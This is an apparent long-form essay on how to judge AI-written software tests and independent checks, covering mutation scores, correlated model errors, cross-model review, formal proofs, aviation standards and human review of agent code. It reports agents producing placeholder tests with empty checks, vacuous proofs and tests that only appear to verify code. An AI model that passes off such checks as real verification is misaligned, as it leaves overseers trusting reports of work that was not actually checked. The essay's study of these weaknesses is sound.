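An engineer can evaluate a test by deliberately breaking the function it covers and checking whether the test fails. Researchers do this with thousands of tests at a time. They also measure how many tests run, how much code the tests cover, how many old bugs they catch, and whether agents that write tests produce better programs. A test can do well on most of these measures and still not help engineers settle a dispute.

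### Whether the test runs

Many generated tests never produce a verdict. Shi and colleagues tried four prompting methods with each of four models, and about 72% of the results were usable. GPT-5.4 failed to produce a usable test 13.4% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 15.3%, Gemma 4 31B 17.5% and Qwen3-Coder-30B 65.3%. Asking for a plan before the test cut the failure rate across the four models from 32.7% to 21.5%.

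In 623 cases, the test ran but its expected result differed from the function's output. The researchers count these as errors because they assume the functions are correct. In a dispute, the function may be wrong, so such a test may be the most worth reading.

A test can also run without errors and check nothing. One of the four methods used an external tool called Panta, which left a placeholder instead of a real test in 1,073 of 3,580 cases. The placeholder contained an empty check that did not test the function. Shi and colleagues removed these placeholders before scoring, but a dashboard that only counted passing tests would have included them.

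### Coverage and the choice of a model

Tool builders used to aim for tests that built, ran reliably and increased coverage. Meta's TestGen-LLM, from 2024, for example, added tests to a project's existing ones and kept only those that met these three conditions. A test could meet all three even if its expected result was wrong. Meta's later work relies more on planted faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* describes a newer Meta system that plants faults of a particular kind and has a model write tests to detect them. Meta also looks for "catching tests", which fail on a proposed change.

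Coverage has some predictive value. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with their fixes. Eleven models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 101,123 tests for these methods. For each method, a model wrote one set of tests from the fixed code and another from the buggy code. A set counted as detecting the bug if at least one of its tests revealed the fault.

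When the models saw the fixed code, those whose tests covered more branches also tended to detect more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 (1 is perfect), but from only 13 data points, one per model setting. Among different samples of one model's tests, the correlation was usually below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help a company choose between models, but it is little help in judging which of one model's sets of tests is better.

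When the models saw the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, no matter how the researchers compared the tests. This is the relevant case in a dispute, because at least one engineer thinks the code is wrong.

The share of planted faults detected was an equally good guide to a model's ability when the code was correct, again with a correlation of 0.86. This measure can't be used on buggy code, because mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the unmodified program. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak link between the number of tests and the number of real bugs detected.

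### Planted faults

Mutation testing results depend heavily on which faults the tool inserts. When Shi and colleagues altered a value that a function returned, the tests that reached the change detected it about 84% of the time. When they deleted the code that handles an error, the tests detected the deletion only 10% of the time, often because no test had triggered the error. A standard mutation tool gave a much higher score for error handling, about 45%, partly because it could insert faults in fewer than half of the places the researchers examined.

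The tests were also poor at checking the contents of objects, which are bundles of related values. For example, a test might check that a function returns a customer record without checking the name or address in it. Shi and colleagues replaced such contents with default values in 163 cases, and the tests detected only 53 of these changes.

A and B care about only one possible fault, so an average over thousands of others is a poor guide for them.

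### Bugs from a project's past

Planted faults are often artificial, but most projects have a supply of real ones in their history. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a software company's account of an evaluation on its own product, describes how to use them:

1. Find a bug that somebody has already fixed.
2. Undo the fix in a copy of the product, and confirm by hand that the bug is back.
3. Run the same tests on the released product and on the copy.
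4. Keep a test as a detector of that bug if it passes on the released product and fails on the copy.

The second step matters more than it seems to, because undoing a fix made no difference to the product's behaviour about half the time, and the company discarded those fixes. It also chose quiet bugs, which leave the product seeming to work. With one of them, the product printed the right error message but reported to the calling program that the command had succeeded.

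A model wrote two sets of test scripts for the same requirement under different instructions, one with 20 scripts and the other with five. Both sets looked professional and passed on the released product, but only one detected the bug in the copy that contained it.

For that requirement, detailed test specifications produced worse tests than one-line descriptions, the opposite of what the company had expected. As the specification required, the tests checked the product through its machine-readable output, which one part of the bug didn't affect, so they passed on both versions. The only tests that caught the bug came from a model that had the source code and the one-line descriptions. The tests based on specifications did find two real bugs that the company hadn't known about.

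The evaluation covered two requirements, one product and about 50 tests, with one run in each condition, so it can't show which instructions work best in general. It is more useful as a demonstration of the method. The models didn't write the restored bugs into their tests as correct behaviour, which is a hopeful result about copying. Every prompt told them to report any conflict between the requirement and the product, and to keep the test faithful to the requirement.

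A team can start doing this with the next bug it fixes, without searching its history. While an engineer is working on the fix, the faulty version is still on the project's main branch, so the new test can run there too. The test should fail on the main branch because of the bug, not because of a timeout or a missing file, and pass on the fix.

A team could also use old bugs to estimate the pass rates that Bayes' rule needs. Suppose it restores 20 old bugs one at a time, has a model write a test for each while looking at the buggy code, and finds that 14 of the tests pass despite the bug. Suppose also that 95% of the model's tests pass when the code is correct. A pass then multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which raises a 50% chance to about 58%. A failure lowers the same 50% chance to about 14%. These estimates would be better than a guess but still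 rough, since a project's known bugs are only the ones that somebody found.

Such a record can tell A and B how far to trust a model's tests in general, but not whether day 30 counts.

Tests may catch few new mistakes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) looks at faults in programs that models wrote. The corrected test sets caught at most about 30% of the faults, even with inputs known to trigger them and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

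### Compared with tests that people write

Some comparisons between models and people are badly skewed by how the faults were selected. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* used only planted faults that the projects' own tests had initially missed. Later versions of those tests caught 14% to 30% of the faults that had accumulated in one codebase, which is not a fair measure of human testers because the faults their tests had already caught were excluded.

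In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing tests caught five. But the researchers had shown the model each bug's description and fix, and people had written the existing tests without knowing about the bugs. The result is good evidence that a model can write a regression test once somebody has found and fixed a bug, but not that the model would have found the bug. The human tests covered 85% of lines and the generated tests 88%, even though they differed so much in the bugs they caught, which is another reason not to judge tests by coverage.

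Tests that don't run can also distort a comparison. Al-Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, compares how well human and generated tests detect planted faults. He warns that the scores can't establish which tests are better, because the two sets ran successfully on different subsets of the code. If a model's tests fail to run on the hardest code, its average on the rest may overstate how well it writes tests.

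Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, compared far more tests without running them. They used a program to scan 179,732 test files from AI agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's, all in open-source projects. Agents used unusual inputs more often. Zero, for example, appeared more than twice as often in their tests (27.7% against 11.2%). This is compatible with the finding that models neglect such inputs, because people may neglect them even more.

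The scan has serious problems, though. It missed the plain `assert` statements that many Python programmers use, and Jhanglani and colleagues accept that this invalidates their comparison of how strict the checks are. It found recognisable assertions in only 7% of the human files, compared with 16% of a random sample of the agents' files. If the human files contained fewer tests, that would lower their score for unusual inputs too. The scan also found no tests of negative numbers in either group, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it looked for the single value −1 and Python's parser stores −1 as a minus sign applied to 1.

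The agents' files contained more warning signs of flaky tests (0.41 per file, against 0.30). A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next. The agents more often used random values or opened real files, where a simulated component would have been more consistent. A test can open a file and still be reliable, so these signs don't prove that a test is flaky. But a flaky test is particularly bad for settling a dispute, because each engineer could run it and get the result they wanted.

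*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, August 2026) is the best comparison so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, built a program called Extractor over several weeks and wrote all its tests. In 78% of the episodes in which it wrote or edited tests, nobody had directly asked it to. Leith compared these tests with human-written tests from pandas and Django, a popular web framework. For the first row below, Leith undid the code change that accompanied each test and checked whether the test failed.

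| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when their own change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Faults detected in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Faults detected in any code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Claude's tests were about as good as the human ones on the first three measures. Extractor had never been published, so its code and tests couldn't have been in the model's training data. The last row is less certain because it rests on only 12 flawed tests in total. AI agents did the initial scoring, and people then confirmed each critical flaw.

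One of the flawed Extractor tests was supposed to show that an exact match takes priority over a partial one, but it stored only one item, so either kind of match would find it. The test still passed when Leith disabled exact matching. People make the same sort of mistake. A Django test was meant to check for both an error and a warning, but the error always came first, so the check for the warning never ran.

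The three programs are different, so the comparison doesn't show how Claude and the Django developers would do on the same code. A more important problem for anyone who wants to settle a dispute with such a test is that a test can count as effective even if it expects the wrong result. If Claude misunderstood a requirement and wrote the wrong code and a matching test, that test would still fail when Leith undid the change. Django and pandas have some protection against this, because a second person reviews each change and outside users reported many of the bugs. Leith notes that Extractor had neither. The study shows that Claude's tests are about as sensitive to changes as people's tests, but not whether their expected results are right as often.

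Test quality depends heavily on the model version. Leith also examined tests from Quay, a system for storing software packages. Of 233 tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, 10.3% had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of 214 tests by later models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the newest models in the study, contributed to 102 tests in another project, AWX, and three of those tests had critical flaws. Although people may have edited the tests in both projects, results from 2025 models probably understate how well current models write tests, at least for Claude and Python, which are all that Leith studied.

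### Whether writing tests improves the program

Agents now write many tests for their own use while they work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked at how six models from late 2025 tackled the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The most enthusiastic testers weren't the most successful:

| Model | Attempts with new test files | Problems solved |
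|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 may have tested more than the table suggests, because it could run a project's existing tests or try out code without saving a new file.

Many of these files were hardly tests in the usual sense. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per problem that printed a value and only about five that checked one. The other models that wrote many tests also printed more than they checked. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but it doesn't check whether the value is correct. If an agent writes in a pull request that it tested its change, a reviewer should find out whether the test could have failed. More than half of the checks the agents did write required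 an exact value.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on almost every problem and solved 359, as many as before, although 27 of these were problems it had previously failed. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it solved 304 instead of 317 and read about half as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek solved nine fewer, and Gemini, which they had asked to write more tests, solved five fewer.

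None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only one run per problem under each set of instructions, some of the changes were probably luck. The figures for Kimi suggest that most of the tests didn't affect whether the final code was right. They don't show that its tests were useless, because they are compatible with a real loss of up to six percentage points.

Results were similar on a larger programming task. In a September 2026 experiment, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a complete implementation of Zstd, a widely used compression format. The experiment used 26 prompts, most of which named a testing technique or tool, with 80 runs per prompt at each of two effort levels. The main score was the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

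Naming a testing technique in the prompt rarely helped. The prompt with no advice about testing did better than most of the others, and so did a joke prompt that told the agent to make no mistakes. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. Agents that were given a technique usually wrote the ordinary tests they would have written anyway, then used the technique briefly on something unimportant.

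Some prompts named tools for formal proof, which can show that code meets a precise specification for every possible input. With one such tool, Verus, the agents mostly proved simple facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. Some of the proofs were vacuous. One assumed that three numbers were each above zero and no larger than a certain limit, then concluded the same about two of them. That proof would succeed even if the program were broken, so a reviewer should read what a successful proof proved.

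Random testing had a similar problem, because most random data isn't valid Zstd and the program rejected it before reaching the interesting code. Agents were prompted to use fuzzing in 160 runs, but they generated random inputs with a suitable structure in only 10. About half of those 10 runs found real bugs.

Test-first prompts did poorly, though they changed how the agents worked. In 67 of 160 runs, the agents had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, which never happened without the prompt. The agents also wrote about twice as many tests, but more of those tests avoided the hard cases. For example, Zstd can split data into four streams, and the agents often tested this with four identical streams, which can't reveal that the program has mixed them up.

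This can be reconciled with the finding that tests catch more faults when the model hasn't seen the code. Those tests benefited from better expected results, but troublesome inputs are harder to guess before the code exists. An engineer could try to get both advantages by choosing the input based on the code and the expected result based on the requirement.

The Zstd agents were often bad at choosing test inputs. Part of the format requires a program to read bits in the reverse of the order it wrote them, and many agents got this wrong. Their tests missed the mistake because the data was palindromic, or the same in both directions. Reading 0110 in the wrong order still gives 0110, whereas 0010 would have exposed the bug. In one run, the agent correctly identified the bit order as a risk, worked out the answer separately and audited its code, but then it tested the code with a palindrome and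 the test passed.

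## Whether a second check is independent of the first

Suppose a generated test supports A's code but B still isn't convinced. They could ask for another test, have a second model review the code, or try to prove it correct. If the second check also supports A, how much that result should count depends on whether the two checks tend to make the same mistakes.

Two checks are independent if the chance that one errs is the same whether or not the other does. If each errs 5% of the time and they are independent, the second errs in 5% of the cases where the first is wrong, so both err in 0.25% of all cases (0.05 × 0.05).

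A correlation *r* measures how far the errors coincide. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. For two checks with the same error rate *p*:

```
P(both err) = p² + r × p(1 − p)
```

If each check has an error rate *p* of 5% and the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong at once about 2.6% of the time, about ten times as often as if their errors were independent. When the first check is wrong, the second is also wrong about 53% of the time.

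Correlated checks disagree less often than independent ones, so an engineer who judges pairs of checks by how often they agree can choose the less reliable pair. If each check only accepts or rejects the code, the independent pair disagrees in 9.5% of cases and the correlated pair in under 5%. But when the independent pair agrees, it is wrong about 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the correlated pair.

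Independence isn't enough by itself, of course. A coin toss is independent of any test and useless as a second opinion.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers relied on second versions of software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Some advocates also wanted to test safety-critical software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever the two agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the expected results by hand.

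*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

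Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Programs from both universities had the same faults. One common mistake was to forget that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think an unclear specification had caused any of the shared faults. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

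Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small program and didn't claim that extra versions were useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. Of 69 agent-written programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies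 made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same inputs.

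### One description for the code and the tests

Engineers sometimes write a precise description of how a system should behave, called a model (unrelated to language models), and use a tool to generate the code from it. A tool can also generate tests from the same model, but Pretschner and Philipps (2005) warn in *Methodological Issues in Model-Based Testing* that the code is then in effect "tested against itself". If the model mistakenly rules out refunds on day 30, the code will too, and the tests will still pass.

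Such tests can still reveal a fault in the code generator or a wrong assumption about the hardware, the operating system or older software, but not a mistake in the description. Pretschner and Philipps would ideally use separate descriptions for the code and the tests, though they acknowledge that this is the most expensive arrangement.

A language model that writes a function and then a test for it also bases both on the same interpretation of the request. This is worse in one respect than basing both on a written design, because nobody can inspect the model's interpretation.

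### A fresh session of the same model

Starting a new conversation removes what the model wrote while producing the code, including any misreading it would otherwise carry into the test. It doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a model that takes "within 30 days" to exclude day 30 will probably do the same in the next session.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how independently AI-written programs fail. Twelve models each made several attempts at 224 programming problems. The researchers then grouped the programs in fives and took a majority vote. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups drawn from at least two models achieved 44%. Varying the prompt hardly helped, even when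 it asked for an unconventional solution. Most of the models were small or fairly old.

Models also tend to approve their own answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models check solutions to mathematical, logical and factual problems, and found that models gained the least from checking their own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models already check themselves while they work, so checking again adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

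Self-preference only partly explains why models miss errors in their own answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests how well models check advanced mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worse at finding errors in Gemini's answers than in any other model's, so those errors may just have been hard to spot.

### A different model

Using another company's model removes the habits specific to the first one. But the two models probably learned from much of the same public text, and their makers train them in similar ways. Both models will also receive the same ambiguous policy.

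When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that erred on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

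The newest models don't seem to be an exception. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges with that correlation each err 8% of the time, the formula predicts that both will err in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. The correlation hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, which suggests that little of it came from hard questions that any judge would get wrong.

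Adding more models therefore brings less evidence than the number of votes suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of *n* is worth:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models together were equivalent to 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem with nine models from seven families. Meta's panel of judges, which rates candidate catches, could have the same problem.

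A majority vote can be less accurate than one of the models voting. In the Colombian study, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting didn't always select it.

A model from a different company is a reasonable first guess for one that errs differently, but a team would do better to measure how much the models' errors overlap. Lu and colleagues found that checking worked best across model families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, and in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's.

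A team could use old bugs to test whether two models' misses are independent. Suppose it restores 20 old bugs and each model misses 8. If the misses were independent, both models would miss about 8 × 8 / 20, or 3.2, of the same bugs. If they actually share 7 misses, the second model has caught only one bug that the first didn't. The team might still want to catch that bug, but it shouldn't treat the two models' agreement as much stronger evidence than one model's verdict.

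### When the reviewer makes the code worse

A reviewer can also introduce errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a changed version, and hidden tests graded the result.

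| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Codex gained a lot from reviewing its own drafts, so a second look by the same model can be worthwhile. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its drafts, but it had taken more than twice as long as Codex to write each one. Xiang and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, suggest that Claude had already done most of the checking while writing.

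Codex's review made Claude's work worse partly because few of the drafts were wrong to begin with. Codex fixed 3 of the 10 wrong drafts but broke 13 of the 106 that were right. At those rates, its review would fix as many drafts as it broke only if about 29% of them started out wrong, though that figure is rough because it depends on three fixes.

The experiment had other limits. The fall from 91.4% to 82.8% was barely statistically significant, and at least one of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program. A reviewer that could run code would probably have broken fewer programs. Xiang and colleagues also suspect that having to return a whole program encouraged Codex to rewrite too much. In one case, Codex replaced a working method with one that failed.

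"You always want a more capable model to review your work," Xiang said in LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026). The advice is sensible, but teams already using the best model available to them can't follow it. In this experiment, no pairing did better than Claude alone, which cost about $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 for Codex with Claude as reviewer.

The results don't rule out using a weaker reviewer, as long as it can't overrule the writer. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Engineers could likewise treat a reviewer's rewrite as a reason to find an input on which the two versions differ and work out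 what should happen there. In the refund dispute, that input would be day 30.

### Only the specification

A model that sees only the specification can't copy an expected result from the code, and experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues showed that this is a large benefit. But this model can still misread the specification in the same way as the model that wrote the code. If the shop's policy page contains a typo, both models will receive it.

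Knight and Leveson's students and Ron and colleagues' agents worked without seeing one another's code, yet their programs failed on some of the same inputs. The overlap is probably worst where engineers most need help. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs shared more failures on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. On one problem they examined closely, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Even checks that fail on different inputs may therefore be based on the same misunderstanding.

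Two specifications would help if different people wrote them. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that compared two separately written specifications before anyone wrote the programs. They contrast it with another experiment in which one person wrote all the specifications in three specification languages, so that only the notation was independent. Asking a model to restate the refund policy before it writes a test has the same weakness, and the restatement may be clearer but still give the wrong day.

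### A formal proof

A proof covers every permitted input, so it removes the risk that two sets of tests both miss the same one. The model's reliability also matters much less, because a separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if the model has made a mistake in the argument.

The checker can't determine whether the model proved the right thing. A model could easily prove that, for every whole number of days, `refund_allowed(days)` is true exactly when `days < 30`. The proof would be valid, but a customer who came back on day 30 would still be refused a refund. If one model writes both the code and the statement to prove, the problem that Pretschner and Philipps described remains, even with a formal proof. The statement can also be vacuous, as some were in the Zstd experiment.

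A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code it covers. The refund function receives the number of days from another part of the program, which may miscount them. Pretschner and Philipps argue that engineers therefore still have to run a verified system with its real hardware, operating system and older software.

Somebody has to read the statement and the assumptions. For a complicated program, such as one that sorts records quickly, this can be far easier than reading the code, because "the output contains the same records in order" is a short statement. For A's function it is no easier, since the statement and the code are almost identical.

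### Who may check safety-critical software

DO-178C is the standard that American and European regulators accept for software in aircraft. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety. Of the 71 objectives at level A, 30 require independence, which for verification means that someone other than the developer does the checking. The person who wrote a piece of code should not also write its detailed tests. At level C, only five objectives require independence.

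IEEE 1012, a broader standard for checking systems and software, also covers who controls the checkers. In its strictest arrangement, they form their own understanding of the problem, report to different managers from the developers and have a separate budget, so a developer under pressure to finish can't simply tell them to stop looking.

These rules reduce blind spots and conflicts of interest, but they can't guarantee that errors are statistically independent. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, yet their programs' failures were not independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical software, nobody can establish by experiment that separately written versions fail independently. For example, if the target is less than one failure in a billion hours, a single test of that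 length would take more than 100,000 years.

DO-178C allows a tool to do a human verifier's work. If the tool replaces a required step and nobody checks its output, it normally needs qualification, which means evidence that it does a defined job reliably. That evidence would be difficult to produce for a language model that can give different answers to the same question and that its maker may update at any time. If a person checks everything the model produces, qualification may be unnecessary, but then that person is doing the verification.

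DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't address whether two models, or two sessions of one model, could count as two people. Aviation regulators' main AI publications in 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper, mostly concern machine learning in aviation systems rather than language models that write or check ordinary software. If an engineer prompts one model for the code and another for the tests, the most natural reading of the standard is probably that the engineer developed both.

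## Oversight when the same system writes the code and its tests

Most software doesn't have to meet an aviation standard, so each company can decide who writes its tests and who reads them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

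### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose the shop's manager has ruled that day 30 counts, and the engineers want a model to write a new refund function. One engineer could first write tests that check that the function grants a refund on days 10 and 30 and refuses one on day 31. If the model's function passes, the engineer knows first-hand what the shop wants in those three cases and that the code does it.

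The engineer doesn't know how the function behaves in cases the tests don't cover. It might grant refunds on orders that the shop hasn't delivered yet, or write customers' card numbers to a log file, and still pass. *Releasing AI-generated software*, by the programmer Seemann (2026), says that the most common mistake in test-driven development is leaving out a test. An engineer who misunderstood the manager would also write tests based on that misunderstanding, and the model would write code to match.

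Alternatively, the model could write both the function and the tests, and people could review only the tests, as madewithlove recommends. The reviewer checks whether each expected result is what the feature should do. This takes knowledge of the business more than programming skill, so the shop's manager might be a better reviewer than either A or B.

A reviewer who reads the tests can catch a wrong rule, but is much less likely to notice a missing one. In madewithlove's late-fee example, a reviewer could correct the amount and the deadline without noticing that no test checks whether the fee appears on the invoice. A reviewer may also approve a wrong answer because it looks plausible, or trust a test's name when the test checks something else.

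In the third arrangement, the model writes everything and people see only a report that all the tests passed. They don't know which inputs or expected results the tests used, so a test that enforces a fault looks the same to them as a good one.

In *AI-generated tests as ceremony*, Seemann (2026) imagines a model that writes a program in machine code, which you can't read, and then a second machine-code program that supposedly tests the first. The second program might only appear to run tests. Seemann argues that if nobody reads the code or the tests, it hardly matters what language they are in.

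| Who does what | What the overseer knows first-hand | What can reach release unseen |
|---|---|---|
| People write the tests and a model writes the code | The expected results, and that the code produces them | Faults in cases nobody tested, and people's own misunderstandings |
| A model writes both and people review the tests | The expected results that they read and accepted | Missing tests, plausible wrong answers, and tests that don't check what they seem to |
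| A model writes both and people see only a pass | That a program reported success | Any fault that the tests miss or share with the code |

People in the third position can still learn from a project's old bugs how well the process usually works, but not what this function does on day 30.

### Whether anyone has to read the code

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code readable. On 23 July 2026, in a post that Seemann quotes, he announced a strategy to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because reading it would cancel out their speed. Instead, he made the code pass many kinds of check, including unit tests, mutation testing, coverage and quality metrics, and reported very high confidence in the result.

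The post started an argument between people who insisted on reading every line and people who thought reading code was a waste of time. Kindel (2026), in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, argued with both sides but thought Martin was right. The developer Peter Steinberger was working this way before Martin. In January, Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, quoted him as saying "most code I don't read".

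How much an overseer knows without reading the code depends on who writes or reviews the tests, though. Martin's list includes Gherkin tests, which state requirements in near-English sentences, such as "Given an order delivered 30 days ago, when the customer asks for a refund, then the shop grants it". A person who writes or approves those sentences knows the expected results. If agents write them and nobody reviews them, the overseer knows only that everything passed. Martin doesn't say in his post which of these he means. Coverage and mutation testing can't replace a person's review, because neither shows whether the expected results are right.

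Seemann's October answer raises the objection that someone who doesn't read the code can't know whether it is correct, then dismisses it as an old programmer's knee-jerk reaction. Programmers have always read code, believed it was right and found bugs in it later. Seemann had been more sceptical in January about agents checking other agents, but by October saw no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models. Seemann doesn't claim that such a process exists yet, but says it would only have to work better than the one run by people.

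Seemann reports that Martin has since "walked back" the use of this harness (the surrounding set of constraints), and warns that prominent programmers now change their minds about these tools within months. Retreating from the harness doesn't necessarily mean returning to reading every line, so it doesn't settle the argument for either side.

*The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a bug that is awkward for both camps. Claude added a button to an app so that users could say they were going to a show. Pressing it was also supposed to create a post for their friends. More than 150 tests that exercised the whole app passed, and Meiklejohn read the change and thought it looked right. A few days later, Meiklejohn noticed that the feed was quiet. If a show lacked a certain identifier, the code sent the database an empty value, the database rejected it, and the error handling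 hid the failure. Users saw a confirmation, but no post appeared.

Presumably no test had used a show without the identifier. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* found a similar pattern in its evaluation. Tests caught the easy bugs whatever instructions the model had, but they caught a hard bug only if they could recreate the internal state in which it occurred.

In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025), who co-created the Django web framework, requires two kinds of evidence with every change. The engineer first tries the feature by hand, then adds an automated test that fails if somebody undoes the change. Willison warns against skipping the manual check because there is an automated test, having tried that and quickly regretted it almost every time. This is good advice, but one manual check on an ordinary show would have missed Meiklejohn's bug, so somebody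 also had to think of trying an unusual show.

### Who answers for the result

Willison's other argument is about responsibility: "A computer can never be held accountable." Willison calls it a dereliction of duty for an engineer to submit a thousand lines of untested AI-written code and leave the real work to the reviewer.

Seemann reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Even if AI-written software had fewer defects than any comparable software written by people, it would still have some, and a few would be serious. A company or a court might then look for somebody to blame. Seemann imagines a trial in which the engineer protests that the model wrote the bug, and the judge replies that the engineer signed off on the release.

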